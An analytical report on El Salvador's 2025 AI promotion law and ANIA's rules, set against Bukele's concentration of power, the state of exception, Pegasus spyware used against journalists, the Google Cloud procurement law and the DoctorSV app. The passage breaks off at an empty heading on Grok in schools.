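# El Salvador's 2025 AI promotion law and the Bukele government's technology partnerships

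## El Salvador's government, its powers and its record on surveillance

El Salvador is a Central American republic of about six million people. In February 2025 its Legislative Assembly passed Legislative Decree 234, the AI promotion law, which was meant to make the country an attractive place to build and run AI. The law created a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, ANIA, whose director the president appoints, and it protects registered developers from some kinds of liability. The government of President Nayib Bukele has also signed agreements with Google Cloud and with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is putting AI tutors into public schools. Officials advertise the light regulation. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes Stacy Herbert, who directs the National Bitcoin Office, calling the country "the World's AI Sandbox"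 in April 2026.

A law like this gives the people who apply it a lot of discretion, so it matters who they are and who can overrule them.

### Bukele and the Legislative Assembly

Bukele was mayor of the small town of Nuevo Cuscatlán and then of the capital, San Salvador, both times for left-wing parties, before winning the presidency in 2019. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with soldiers and armed guards to press lawmakers into approving his programme, according to the background chapter of *Project Torogoz* (2022), a study by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society.

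In May 2021 lawmakers loyal to Bukele removed and replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). The new chamber ruled the same year that a president could run for immediate re-election, which the constitution had forbidden. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms worldwide, notes that many people question the chamber's legitimacy. Bukele won the 2024 election in a landslide, and his party, Nuevas Ideas, won a legislative supermajority, helped in part by favourable changes to the electoral rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025). In January 2025 the assembly gave itself the power to amend the constitution in a single session, when amendments had previously needed the approval of two successive legislatures. In July it abolished presidential term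 limits.

Only three of the assembly's 60 deputies belong to the opposition, so the president's bills pass regardless of objections, and sometimes without debate. WOLA's *El Salvador* (2025), from a Washington group that monitors human rights in Latin America, reports that the assembly passed the Foreign Agents Law of May 2025 without public debate, although the law requires anyone who receives foreign money to register with the Interior Ministry and taxes that money at 30 percent. The Due Process of Law Foundation's *La Constitución de El Salvador en peligro* (2024) describes the legislature more harshly, as an arm that carries out the executive's designs. The foundation is a critic, but the vote counts give little reason to dispute its description. The assembly's approval of the AI promotion law is therefore almost no evidence that anyone scrutinized the text.

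### The state of exception

The assembly first approved the state of exception on 27 March 2022, after a burst of killings left more than 80 people dead. This emergency regime suspends some constitutional rights. The constitution treats it as temporary, but lawmakers have renewed it about once a month since. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports the 57th extension, which runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026.

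The original decree, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Régimen de Excepción* (2022), suspended guarantees in articles 7, 12, 13 and 24 of the constitution, which cover freedom of association, the right to legal defence, the limit on detention without a judge, and the privacy of correspondence and telecommunications. By 2024, the suspension covered only three rights, which La Prensa Gráfica's *Asamblea mantiene suspensión de tres derechos constitucionales* (2024) lists as private communications, the three-day limit on detention and legal defence. Parada's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026) still counted three in September 2026. EU SEE (2026), a project that monitors conditions for civil society, also lists freedom of association, probably carrying over the 2022 wording. All of these sources include private communications, the suspension most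 relevant to surveillance, which applies to the whole population, including people the police do not suspect of anything.

The government defends the emergency by its results. Official figures put homicides at 105 per 100,000 people in 2015 and at a historic low in 2024. Juan Pappier, a harsh critic, acknowledged in testimony to a US congressional commission on behalf of Human Rights Watch that people across the country consistently report feeling safer (Pappier, 2026, *Statement of Juan Pappier*). Bukele's approval remains high. It is harder to say how much of the fall in homicides the emergency caused, because the sharp decline began in 2019, three years before the decree. US indictments allege that Bukele's officials had been negotiating with MS-13 gang leaders since that year, offering looser prison conditions and protection from extradition in return for fewer killings and electoral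 support. The government has also restricted access to crime data and changed which deaths count as homicides.

By September 2026 the authorities had detained at least 93,162 people under the state of exception, and humanitarian groups had recorded more than 6,400 complaints of abuse and 570 deaths in custody, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). Pappier, using government figures, estimated that roughly 90 percent of detainees were still awaiting trial. Bukele says that police everywhere make mistakes and that the courts will eventually free the innocent. Pappier replied that the courts cannot do this because they lack independence and some are hearing cases against as many as 1,800 people at once. The US State Department's 2024 human rights report found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses", though it also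 mentioned complaints of extrajudicial executions and disappearances.

The stated grounds for the September decree were drug trafficking that finances gangs, attempts to recruit young people, and gang symbols painted on buildings. Fifty-seven deputies voted for the extension without debating it.

### Bitcoin, tax breaks and the laws of November 2024

AI is the second technology on which Bukele has staked the country's image. In 2021 El Salvador became the first state to make bitcoin legal tender. That year, businesspeople, journalists and activists complained that someone had used their personal data without permission in Chivo, the state-backed bitcoin wallet. The assembly made use of the currency voluntary in 2025, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, with which the government had reached a $1.4 billion agreement. The U.S. Commerce Department's *El Salvador Country Commercial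 Guide* now says that bitcoin is no longer legal tender. The government also courts technology companies with tax breaks under Decree 722, the Law for the Promotion of Technological Innovation and Manufacturing, which Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *El Salvador* lists among the country's main industrial policy laws.

El Salvador adopted a general data protection law and a cybersecurity law in November 2024. The *Ley para la Protección de Datos Personales* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2024) is a fairly conventional data protection statute on paper. It lets people see the data that others hold about them, have it corrected or deleted, object to or limit its use, and move it elsewhere. They may also learn who stores it, including outside cloud providers. Correction requests are free, and the data holder has twenty working days to answer. The law classes biometric and health information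 as sensitive. However, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing data, and another is any purpose in the public interest.

Under Article 3, the law does not apply to processing for public security, defence, state security or the prevention and investigation of crime. It requires only that such work respect due process and human rights. A Salvadoran therefore cannot use the law to find out what information the police hold on them, or to correct it.

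The cybersecurity law, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Decreto N.° 143*, created the State Cybersecurity Agency (ACE). The agency sets security standards for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure and audits them. It can also demand information it needs to prevent or manage an attack, with names removed where possible. The president appoints its Director General to a renewable three-year term. A second director has the power to impose penalties, but the president appoints that person too, which weakens the separation as a safeguard. ACE has administrative and financial autonomy, but its national cybersecurity policy needs the president's approval.

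Critics first objected to the agency, ACE. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador* (2024) objected that a presidential appointee would hold sweeping powers with little oversight. In a statement reproduced in El Salvador Now's *Organizaciones piden vetar nuevas Leyes de Ciberseguridad y Datos Personales* (2024), six organisations, including the Association of Journalists of El Salvador (APES) and the human rights group Cristosal, asked Bukele to veto or return both laws because of ACE's "almost unlimited power". The specialists interviewed for La Prensa Gráfica's *Temen opacidad y censura con nuevas leyes sobre datos y ciberseguridad* (2024) also feared control from the presidency, as well as censorship.

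Critics argue that the data law's deletion rules could enable censorship. The law calls for the removal or correction of "inexact" personal data, and an official embarrassed by a news story could claim that the story contains some. The Inter American Press Association's *El Salvador* warns that officials could use this right to be forgotten to make a newspaper hand over material to ACE. But El Faro, the country's best-known investigative outlet, points out that a deletion request fails where the data are necessary for freedom of expression. Whether that exception protects anyone depends on who rules on it, and a regulator under the president is poorly placed to judge disputes between the president's officials and the press. Most of these objections came within weeks of the vote and describe what officials could do with the laws rather than anything they had done.

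### The Pegasus infections

The evidence on spyware comes from the phones themselves. Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It gives its operator access to a target's phone and can often install itself without the owner tapping anything.

In September 2021 a group of Salvadoran journalists checked their phones with a free tool from Amnesty International, saw signs of possible infection and contacted the helpline of Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Access Now and Citizen Lab then collected logs from the phones, with the owners' consent, and searched them for processes and other traces that they associate with Pegasus spyware. Amnesty's laboratory reviewed a sample of the cases and agreed with their findings.

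The researchers confirmed that Pegasus spyware infected 37 phones belonging to 35 people between July 2020 and November 2021. Twenty-two of the 35 worked at El Faro. The others included staff of five other news outlets and of two civil society groups, Cristosal and Fundación DTJ. Logs on 16 of the phones also showed that the spyware had sent data out, in several cases gigabytes of it. Pegasus tries to erase those traces, so the other 21 phones may have lost data too. Óscar Martínez of El Faro had 42 separate infections. This shows that he was targeted repeatedly, but not necessarily that the operator made 42 decisions to spy on him, since a phone may have to be infected again each time it restarts.

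The count of 35 is a minimum. Reader Supported News' *A Hacked Newsroom Brings a Spyware Maker to US Court*, which covers the lawsuit over the hacking, reports at least 260 attacks and notes that infections are harder to confirm on Android phones, which most Salvadorans use. The study also cannot provide an infection rate among journalists, because its cases began with people who already had reason to worry.

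Citizen Lab's internet scans found a Pegasus operator, which it named TOROGOZ, that had worked almost exclusively inside El Salvador since at least November 2019. The technical evidence linking TOROGOZ to the hacked journalists is limited to one attack on an El Faro reporter, Carlos Martínez, which failed because the exploit did not work on his phone's software version. The other evidence is circumstantial. The targets covered domestic affairs of little interest to a foreign state, and the infections clustered around times when they were working on stories that mattered to the government, such as its alleged pact with MS-13. Citizen Lab did not conclusively name a customer but thought it "very likely" that TOROGOZ was the Salvadoran government. That seems fair, since NSO's customers are states and it is hard to think of another state that would want to read the messages of two dozen Salvadoran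 reporters for over a year.

Bukele's office denied to Reuters that El Salvador was a client of NSO Group, according to the University of Toronto's *Spyware investigations involving U of T’s Citizen Lab reveal targets*. No contract has surfaced, so nothing public disproves the denial outright.

In 2020, Citizen Lab had also identified a Salvadoran client of a different product, Circles, from a company affiliated with NSO. Circles can locate a phone and in some cases intercept unencrypted calls and texts. It works through the mobile network's signalling system without touching the phone, so examining the phone would not reveal it.

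### Surveillance and policing since 2022

Within three months of the Pegasus report, legal changes had given the state more power to conduct surveillance. In February 2022 the assembly allowed police-controlled "digital agents" to carry out undercover operations online with the attorney general's approval and no court order. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador’s Broad Computer Crime Laws Threaten Rights* (2022) criticised this reform. In March the state of exception suspended the constitutional guarantee of private communications, so there is now much less legal protection against interception. How often the police use these powers is not public.

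The main human rights accounts contain no evidence that the police use AI to choose whom to arrest. Human Rights Watch found arrests based on tattoos, a person's appearance, uncorroborated phone calls and false reports, and officers told its researchers about daily quotas. Neither its 2026 world report nor Pappier's testimony mentions face recognition, camera networks or predictive software. A reasonable but hypothetical concern is that such tools would speed up bad arrests, especially if they were trained on police files full of fabricated reports.

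The use of Pegasus spyware against reporters suggests that the state probably had both the wish and the means to read its critics' messages. Pegasus is not an AI system, and its use does not show that the government has misused, or will misuse, technology supplied by Google or xAI. But the attorney general, the top judges and the head of the data regulator all owe their posts to the president or his party, so outside scrutiny has to make up for their lack of independence, and that scrutiny has declined. The human rights group Cristosal and the journalists' association APES both closed their Salvadoran offices in 2025. Between May and September that year, at least 140 journalists and human rights defenders fled the country, including some from El Faro, the newsroom where most of the confirmed Pegasus victims had worked.

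## What the AI law and its rules say

Economy minister María Luisa Hayem submitted the AI promotion law to the assembly on 6 February 2025, as a change to that day's agenda, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Unveils New Law to Shape AI Development* (2025), a post on a site that promotes the country. Deputies passed it twenty days later. The law, Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías*, is short and general. The Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) added detail that August with the thirty numbered rules of its *Disposiciones Relativas a la Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025). Some of these rules go further than the law, while others take back part of what it gave to people affected by AI decisions. An agency's resolution ranks below a statute, so the law ought to prevail where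 the two conflict, but someone would have to challenge the rules in court.

### ANIA and its director

ANIA is autonomous on paper, with its own legal personality and budget, though it deals with the executive through the Presidency (Article 7). The president appoints its director for five years, renewable once (Article 10), and can dismiss the director only after a hearing and for listed causes, such as a serious breach of duty (Article 14). Candidates must be over thirty, have worked in AI or a related technology and have a reputation for integrity (Article 12). Ministers, senior judges and their close relatives cannot hold the post (Article 13). The limits on dismissal give a director some protection, but neither the legislature nor any outside panel has a say in the appointment. The first director, Mario Flamenco, came from the National Bitcoin Office, according to El Salvador in English's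 *El Salvador Launches National Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Article 8 makes ANIA both a promoter and a supervisor of AI. It coordinates the state's efforts to encourage AI, helps public bodies adopt it, trains the public and runs the register. It also monitors compliance with the law, but its remedy for violations is to file a complaint with the violator's regulator, if there is one. Neither the law nor its rules give ANIA the power to fine anyone.

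In July 2025 the assembly amended the law through Decree 363, which deals mostly with finances and management. ANIA may now draw on state funds, fees, loans, investment income and private donations (Article 8-A), and its director sets the fees (Article 11). The Court of Accounts audits the budget, but the list of permitted income does not exclude money from companies that ANIA supervises. Under rule 8, the agency's advisory committee has two academics, two industry representatives, someone from the cybersecurity agency ACE, and one member each from health, finance and security, but no one from consumer or human rights groups.

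ANIA also oversees robots. The Robotic Technologies Law of July 2025 covers machines used in health care, transport, public spaces and business, according to Benítez's *El Salvador promotes robotic technologies for commercial, public and healthcare use*. ANIA sorts their operation into three risk levels based on the physical harm they could cause. The law does not cover drones.

### Duties and safeguards in the law

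The law does not ban any use of AI. Under Article 16, joining ANIA's register is mainly a way to obtain the safeguards. A project that uses only open or self-owned data, and is neither commercial nor meant for the general public, has no further requirements to meet. A project that involves the work of public institutions or an already regulated field must also meet technical security standards from ACE and other competent bodies.

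Article 17 requires ANIA to create a framework for assessing AI risks, but makes its requirements binding only on systems that handle confidential, reserved or personal data. This limit is odd because the framework would bind a loyalty-card program that stores customers' names, but not an AI system that opens and closes a dam's gates using only public sensor readings, even though the dam system could kill people.

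Article 18 gives the public its strongest protection. Anyone who uses AI commercially, or to decide on access to rights or services, must tell the user whether AI made or drove the decision. They must also explain the process in terms the user can understand and offer a way to contest the result before a person competent to confirm, change or revoke it. The article has no exceptions and sets no minimum level of harm. Anyone who does not comply also loses the safeguards.

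Article 19 sets out five safeguards. They are open to people and companies on the register who meet whatever technical standards apply to them:

- Judges and other authorities should avoid orders that limit the use of open-domain data, roughly meaning public web content, for research or AI training. The use must still respect intellectual property, privacy and other law.
- Nobody is liable for research, experiments or sandbox tests, even when these go wrong, provided that they do not deploy the system commercially or directly interfere with its users' rights.
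- Developers and operators are not liable when third parties misuse their tools, if they can show reasonable efforts to meet standards of safety, ethics and operation.
- Exporters are not liable for how people use their AI abroad, if they complied with Salvadoran export law and the relevant international agreements.
- Models, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and outputs are free of licence terms that restrict innovation, competition or research, within the limits of intellectual property, privacy and ethics law.

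The protection from liability for misuse by others probably matters most to a company. If a fraudster clones somebody's voice with a commercial tool, the victim cannot recover damages from the toolmaker as long as it made reasonable efforts. The implementing rules define these as proportionate and "commercially viable" measures that a prudent firm would take, a definition that leaves much open to dispute. But the law does not give AI companies general immunity, because the company has to prove its efforts and the safeguard covers only misuse by others. It does not protect the maker of a diagnostic program that misreads a scan while a doctor is using it correctly.

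The research safeguard has an exception that protects a system's users. Read literally, the exception does not cover a pedestrian run over by an experimental delivery vehicle, though a court might well find another route to compensation. The export safeguard can stop a Salvadoran court from finding a company liable, but a court in Mexico or Texas will apply its own law.

Article 26 adds that the state will not restrict the use, modification or development of open-source AI that complies with Salvadoran law and international agreements. According to ForkLog, the National Bitcoin Office said that no state had explicitly given open-source projects such guarantees before.

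### What ANIA's rules added

The rules introduced compulsory registration. It falls on operators whose systems make consequential decisions in one of six areas (rule 11):

- health care, for the main decisions on diagnosis, treatment or emergencies
- credit and insurance for individuals
- biometric identification or categorization of people in public places, in real time or close to it
- the exercise of public powers and access to government services or benefits
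- hiring, firing, promotion and pay, where no human meaningfully oversees the decision
- school admissions, large-scale grading, academic progression and professional licensing

These operators must assess the risks to the people affected, test for bias, prepare for incidents and review how the system performs (rules 14 and 15).

A decision counts as consequential only if the AI was its "controlling factor", meaning that the operator relied mainly on the AI and the decision would have been different without it. An operator can therefore try to stay off the register by arguing that a person made the decision.

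Rule 12 exempts companies that merely supply general-purpose models, programming interfaces, platforms or cloud services. If a ministry used a foreign chatbot to decide who gets a benefit, the ministry would have to register, but the chatbot's maker would not. The rule also exempts systems during training, even on sensitive data, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals.

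Under rule 14, a registered operator in the six areas must prove that it complies by obtaining a certificate from an outside body that ANIA recognises or by joining the sandbox. Rule 16 lists the same two options and adds self-certification, which the company reviews once a year, but doesn't specify who may use it. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital or bank must use one of rule 14's two options or can certify itself under rule 16. Rule 21 adds another route by presuming that anyone with a certificate under a listed international standard complies.

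ANIA has limited power to check these certificates. Rule 19 forbids it to demand trade secrets, source code, model architecture, weights or raw training data, or to order an outside audit of them. It may ask for general descriptions, statistical summaries, performance figures, declarations of compliance and hashes, which are digital fingerprints that show whether a dataset has changed. Under Rule 17, ANIA must confirm that controls exist without reviewing them in technical detail. These limits will reassure companies that fear losing their secrets to a government, but they would also make it hard for ANIA to show that a bias test was a sham.

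When ANIA finds a breach, rule 28 prescribes four steps. ANIA first gives advice and at least sixty days to fix the problem, then sends a formal notice with an offer of technical help, and then issues a compliance order. It refers the case to other authorities only if the violations are both serious and repeated. ANIA can skip these steps if there is a clear and imminent risk of serious harm.

The sandbox under rule 23 is even more lenient. Applicants need a letter describing their innovation, a basic plan for reducing risk and a promise to share what they learn. In return they get twelve months without sanctions, renewable once, plus regulatory feedback and a fast track to certification. Rule 16 treats them as compliant for another year if the system does not change materially, so a participant could operate for three years with little more than a letter and a plan. The law defines a sandbox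 as an isolated virtual environment, but the rules make it a supervised programme that operators of high-stakes systems can apparently join while making decisions about real people. The law's liability protection ends with commercial deployment, so it may not cover operators who do this commercially.

### A refused loan

Suppose a Salvadoran bank buys a credit-scoring model and refuses a woman a loan mainly because of her score. The bank is the operator and must register, but the company that built the model does not have to. The bank must also describe the system to ANIA, summarize its controls and test for bias.

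Under Article 18, the bank must tell the rejected loan applicant that AI made or significantly contributed to the decision, explain how, and let her appeal to a person who can reverse it. Rule 24 requires notice only if no human meaningfully reviewed the decision and the result harmed her rights or finances. If a loan officer properly reviews the score before refusing the loan, rule 24 no longer applies but Article 18 still does, so a compliance officer who read only the rules would wrongly conclude that the bank owed her nothing. If the model had flagged her for suspected fraud, rule 25 would waive the notice where disclosure would undermine fraud detection, but Article 18 has no such exception.

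Rule 26 is titled "Right to Human Review", but it only allows ANIA to publish non-binding guidance on how to design such a review. She can still appeal, since the law requires a competent human, but the bank decides how long she waits and what the reviewer must examine, so it could easily reduce the appeal to a formality.

If the bank ignores her altogether, it forfeits the five safeguards. That matters very little here, because none of them would have covered a loan refusal, which is the bank's own act. She can also complain to ANIA, which will first advise the bank and give it sixty days to act.

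### Police face recognition

The law should be able to deal with police connecting street cameras to software that compares passing faces with a list of wanted people, though there is no good evidence that they do this today.

Real-time biometric identification in public is one of the six registrable uses, and the definition of an operator includes public authorities. Even so, the police would have to register only if the software made consequential decisions. An arrest based on a match should qualify because it affects a person's rights, but the police could reply that an officer looked at the match and made the decision. They could also argue that only recording who attended a protest involves no decision at all, though this may be the use people have most reason to fear.

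A person in the street would not be told that a police camera was using AI. Rule 25 exempts AI that supports law enforcement or national security from the duty to notify, and policing isn't among the areas where rule 24 requires notice. Article 18 might not help either, because it covers commercial use and access to rights or services, and a police camera doesn't obviously involve either. Article 22 requires AI projects to follow the data protection law, but that law does not apply to public security. The only remaining checks are registration with a presidential appointee and perhaps referral to another authority, whose leaders owe their jobs to the president's party.

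### Data protection, open data and licences

Article 28 gives the AI promotion law priority over other statutes, except the data protection and cybersecurity laws. Article 22 puts personal data under the joint supervision of ANIA and ACE. In early coverage, ForkLog, citing the newspaper El Mundo, incorrectly reported that the AI law takes precedence over data protection laws.

The Constitutional Chamber read Article 22 the same way in March 2026. The case, Corte Suprema de Justicia's *57-2025 Inconstitucionalidad* (2026), was about recording phone calls, but the court discussed AI at length because the complainants had left a chatbot's reply in their filing. The judges described ANIA as the body in charge of supervising AI and held that humans must supervise and control automated administrative decisions, before or after they are made. A citizen could cite this against an agency that let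 software decide alone. However, the remarks were an aside, and Bukele's allies put the judges on the court.

The law and its rules define open-domain data differently. The law's definition covers web content that the original owner made available for unrestricted use. The rules' definition covers anything publicly accessible online, including social media posts, and does not mention the owner. A stolen database dumped on a public forum could therefore count as open-domain data under the rules, though not under the law. The data protection law should still cover any personal details in it, but the rules have widened the range of material that companies will feel entitled to train on.

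The texts also seem to conflict over licences. Article 19 frees models and weights from restrictive licence terms, while rule 20 treats proprietary licences as fully valid and does not count standard commercial terms as undue restrictions. The apparent conflict was in the law before ANIA wrote its rules, because Article 23 gives developers exclusive ownership of what they create and forbids others to use proprietary systems without consent. One can reconcile the provisions by reading Article 19 as a ban on unusually abusive terms only, but then it would have little effect. A start-up that relied on Article 19 to reverse-engineer a competitor's closed model would be taking a big risk.

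### The dispute over light regulation

The law favours developers. In *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI*, the lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2025) described it as building a "developer-friendly regulatory ecosystem" instead of limiting what people may do with AI.

Prominent critics have mostly criticized related laws and projects rather than Decree 234 itself. Juanita Goebertus of Human Rights Watch called the 2024 data and cybersecurity laws "a recipe for censorship and opacity", which bears on AI because ACE now shares supervision of the personal data it uses. Global Voices reported that Rafael Aguirre, secretary of a doctors' union, complained about DoctorSV, a government telemedicine app with an AI assistant, saying El Salvador had again become a "testing lab", as it had with bitcoin. The best case against Decree 234 comes from its own articles, which give the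 regulator no power to issue fines or inspect models and also make it responsible for attracting the companies it regulates.

At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Vice-President Félix Ulloa said that the country wants AI to advance with clear rules and a pro-innovation vision, and that the challenge is to build trust, not to slow progress, according to Presidencia de la República de El Salvador's *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026). ANIA's pitch to investors, in El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Opens Door to AI Innovation* (2025), stresses legal certainty, a single office for all procedures and a non-punitive approach. The 2026 national strategy rejects "fear-based restrictions" but promises to prioritize keeping humans in the loop, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Unveils 2026 National AI Strategy* (2026). A UNESCO assessment reportedly gave the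 legal framework a perfect score, though UNESCO prepared it in cooperation with ANIA, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* notes.

Industry makes a more developed argument in *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), a study of 193 legislative initiatives in thirteen Latin American countries. It was written for Niubox, a firm that helps businesses deal with regulation. More than half of the initiatives aimed mainly at controls and restrictions, a reflex the firm calls "tecnopánico", and it presents El Salvador's law as an alternative. The firm has a point, because a small state that copied the European Union's AI Act would need inspectors and laboratories that it doesn't have. But Niubox also warns that ethical principles can turn into symbolic declarations when institutions are weak, and this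 applies at least as much to Article 18 as to any ban.

The law seems to regulate AI lightly rather than leave it unregulated. Borrowers who are refused loans have real rights on paper, but people watched by police cameras have almost none, and enthusiasm for innovation doesn't explain why.

### Enforcement so far

The law took effect in March 2025 and gave ANIA ninety days to issue security criteria and registration rules, so they were due around 9 June. The government was still launching the agency in mid-June. The rules appeared on 25 August, about eleven weeks late, and came into force on 2 September, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* (2025). Rule 13 lists what an application for compulsory registration must contain, but the rules include no such list for the voluntary registration that gives access to the safeguards.

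Operators of systems that were already running had twelve months to register, until September 2026. ANIA has not announced any sanctions that attracted public notice. Timing may partly explain this, since rule 28 allows at least sixty days for the first step, and a bank caught on the first day after the deadline might not have received its first formal notice until November. But ANIA has had over a year to act on systems launched after the rules took effect, because those never had a grace period.

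ANIA has less excuse for its silence about everything else, because Article 8 requires it to report annually on its work and to publicize its activities as widely as possible. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in August 2026 the agency had no website, only an Instagram profile and a Facebook page. It does not appear to have published an annual report or the register. Neither the firm nor the official text lists any amendment to the law after Decree 363.

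The articles don't show whether ANIA is diligently advising banks and hospitals in private or doing nothing. Better evidence would be the number of registered systems, the complaints ANIA has received and the decisions that human reviewers have overturned. Salvadorans currently have no public list where they can check whether a bank or the police have registered an AI system.

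## What the agreements with Google, xAI and other companies promise

Salvadorans cannot read the government's agreement with Google either. On 29 August 2023, eighteen months before the assembly passed the AI promotion law, Google Cloud and the government announced a seven-year partnership to digitize the state. Nearshore Americas (2023) reported that the Ministry of Foreign Relations then classified the contract for seven years, citing possible harm to "international relations". If the ministry keeps to that period, the contract will become public in about 2030, around the time it expires.

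### Google Cloud and the $500 million

Google Cloud's press release *Google plans to establish operations in El Salvador* (2023) sets out Google's side of the deal. The company planned to register a legal entity in the country, open an office and set up a centre to advise local organisations on cloud computing. It would also install Google Distributed Cloud, hardware and software that run Google's cloud services on or near the customer's premises. The government would use this for electronic invoicing and permits. Doctors would get AI tools that give them information in real time, and the school system would get a single data platform for administrators, teachers and parents. The plans all depended on "mutually agreed upon conditions", which are presumably in the classified contract.

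The Salvadoran government already used Google's software widely. In 2021, its education ministry and innovation department adopted Workspace, Google's email and document software, for 83 agencies and more than 1.5 million students and teachers.

A week after the announcement, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador passed *Decreto N.° 840*, the law that funds the partnership. Salvadorans call it the "Google law". It received 65 votes in the then 84-seat assembly, according to Centroamérica360. Article 4 guarantees that state bodies' combined budgets for Google's services can reach at least $500 million over the life of the agreement, and requires the finance ministry to make the money available every year. The $500 million averages about $71 million a year, or roughly $12 per resident annually.

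Newspapers reported that the law requires the state to buy $500 million of services. The decree's wording is a little weaker. Article 4 reserves a budget, and Article 5 lets each institution decide whether it needs anything Google sells, so the decree alone does not require the state to spend the whole amount. But Article 1 makes the state's commitments under the Google agreement binding, and those could well include a minimum purchase. Only the classified contract could show whether the newspapers are right.

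Officials nevertheless talked about the deal as if Google were bringing the money. One deputy promised more investment and new jobs, according to La Página's *Diputados aprueban acuerdo entre Google y El Salvador*. The assembly's president, Ernesto Castro, said the country was now attractive to investors, according to El Salvador Info's *Salvadoran Congress approves agreement between Google and El Salvador*. Another official called the $500 million "a seed" and expected Google to invest in infrastructure in return, in an interview reproduced in El Salvador Now's *El Salvador to Pay Google $500 Million* (2023).

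The $500 million goes from Salvadoran taxpayers to Google in exchange for services, so it isn't a foreign investment, which is money that a company puts into a country at its own risk. Google did open an office in San Salvador, and its presence might persuade other companies to come, so the officials' hopes had some basis. But Nearshore Americas found that neither Google nor the government gave details of how much the company would spend in El Salvador or whether it would hire locally. Google counted the expansion towards a $1.2 billion plan for Latin America without giving El Salvador's share. Economy minister María Luisa Hayem described the law more accurately than her colleagues when she told deputies that it would let public institutions adopt the technology they need.

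### How agencies buy from Google

Decree 840 exempts these purchases from the Public Procurement Law, which normally requires free competition and publicity. Suppose the tax authority wants software that detects fake invoices. It signs an affiliation agreement with Google and describes what it needs. Google proposes a product, and the authority's staff check whether it fits. If it does, they confirm that the authority has the money and draw up an order, which the head of the institution or a delegate signs. The order binds both sides. If nothing Google offers is suitable, the authority can hold an ordinary public tender.

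The staff therefore check Google's offer against their own list of requirements and never have to compare it with a competitor's price. Article 14 seems to let an agency skip Google and go straight to a tender, but its muddled drafting leaves it unclear whether the agency needs a special reason to do so, and an official who wants to avoid trouble will probably order from Google.

Article 12 requires the ministry in charge to hear Google's opinion before issuing guidelines on how agencies should use the partnership. Under Article 15, disputes go to whatever mechanism Google and the executive branch agree on.

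Each order has a supervisor who checks that Google has met its terms, writes progress reports and signs a record of each delivery together with the company. Proof of payment goes into the purchasing unit's file, and internal auditors oversee the process. The files stay inside each institution, and the decree doesn't require anyone to add up the orders and publish the total.

In the week of the vote, economists and opposition legislators argued that the law might be unconstitutional because it let the government bypass established purchasing procedures, according to El Salvador Now's *More Gaps Found in "Google Legislation" in El Salvador* (2023). Any challenge would have had to go to the Constitutional Chamber, whose judges Bukele's allies had installed two years earlier.

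Google has kept part of its promise. It opened its Salvadoran office in 2024. *El Salvador Strengthens Digital Modernization with Google Cloud Platform Training* (2025), published by El Salvador in English, reports that by February 2025 public servants from the finance ministry, the attorney general's office, the consumer ombudsman and several other bodies had attended a workshop on Google's cloud platform. An office and a workshop are small results for a programme of this size, and neither shows that Google Distributed Cloud is running or which agencies use it. The $500 million is a planned figure from 2023, not a record of what Google has received. The signed delivery records would show both how much Google has received and whether the system is in use, and by which agencies.

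### DoctorSV

The government's best-known AI service is DoctorSV, a phone app that offers free virtual consultations with doctors assisted by AI. It started in 2025 with support from Google and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Bukele announced a second phase in April 2026 in an address to the nation, with managers from Google Cloud and CAF beside him.

The second phase targets chronic disease. As Global Voices describes it, the patient fills in a questionnaire, and an AI assistant combines the answers with medical records to estimate the risk of illness. It then orders laboratory tests without an in-person appointment. When the results come back, the assistant gives a diagnostic classification to a doctor, who treats the patient through the app. Afterwards it sends messages and schedules calls to keep patients on their treatment. Bukele compared this follow-up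 to having "a person" assigned to every Salvadoran, which he said even private medicine could not offer.

The main medical risk seems to be that a doctor gets involved late in the process. A doctor can correct a wrong classification on the screen, but if the assistant underestimates a diabetic's risk at the questionnaire stage, it may order no tests, and then no doctor has a reason to look at her case. Rafael Aguirre of the social security doctors' union said that without face-to-face examination, doctors may detect complications late or miss them. A publication in The Lancet, however, presented the programme as a model for other places with few resources, and CAF has expressed similar hopes.

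DoctorSV's value to patients depends on what other care they can get. A farmer who lives hours from a clinic is probably better off with a video call than with nothing. Iván Solano, president of the Medical College, told the BBC that doctors don't oppose the app and that it might be an immediate solution for some Salvadorans. He complained that it gets preferential treatment in budget and supplies while the rest of the health system has shortages. Public health care reportedly lost more than 7,700 workers to layoffs in 2025. If the app takes money from clinics, some patients will need it only because their clinic got worse.

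Solano also criticized the use of a loan to pay for the app, because a health service needs money every year and a loan runs out. Salvadorans will have to repay the loan whether or not the app lasts.

Cybersecurity experts warned that there was "still not enough information" to guarantee the safety of patients' medical records. Their warning carries more weight because hackers broke into Salvadoran government institutions several times in 2024. Patients would want to know where their records are stored, whether Google's staff can open them, how long the state keeps them and whether anyone may train AI on them. ANIA's rules would not necessarily make any of this public. The health authorities could argue that DoctorSV does not belong on the compulsory register because a doctor makes the diagnosis, and a company that only supplies the cloud service or the model is exempt anyway.

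The number of downloads or consultations would show that people use DoctorSV. To find out whether it makes them healthier, researchers would have to compare its patients with similar patients at ordinary clinics and count missed diagnoses in both groups.

### Grok in public schools

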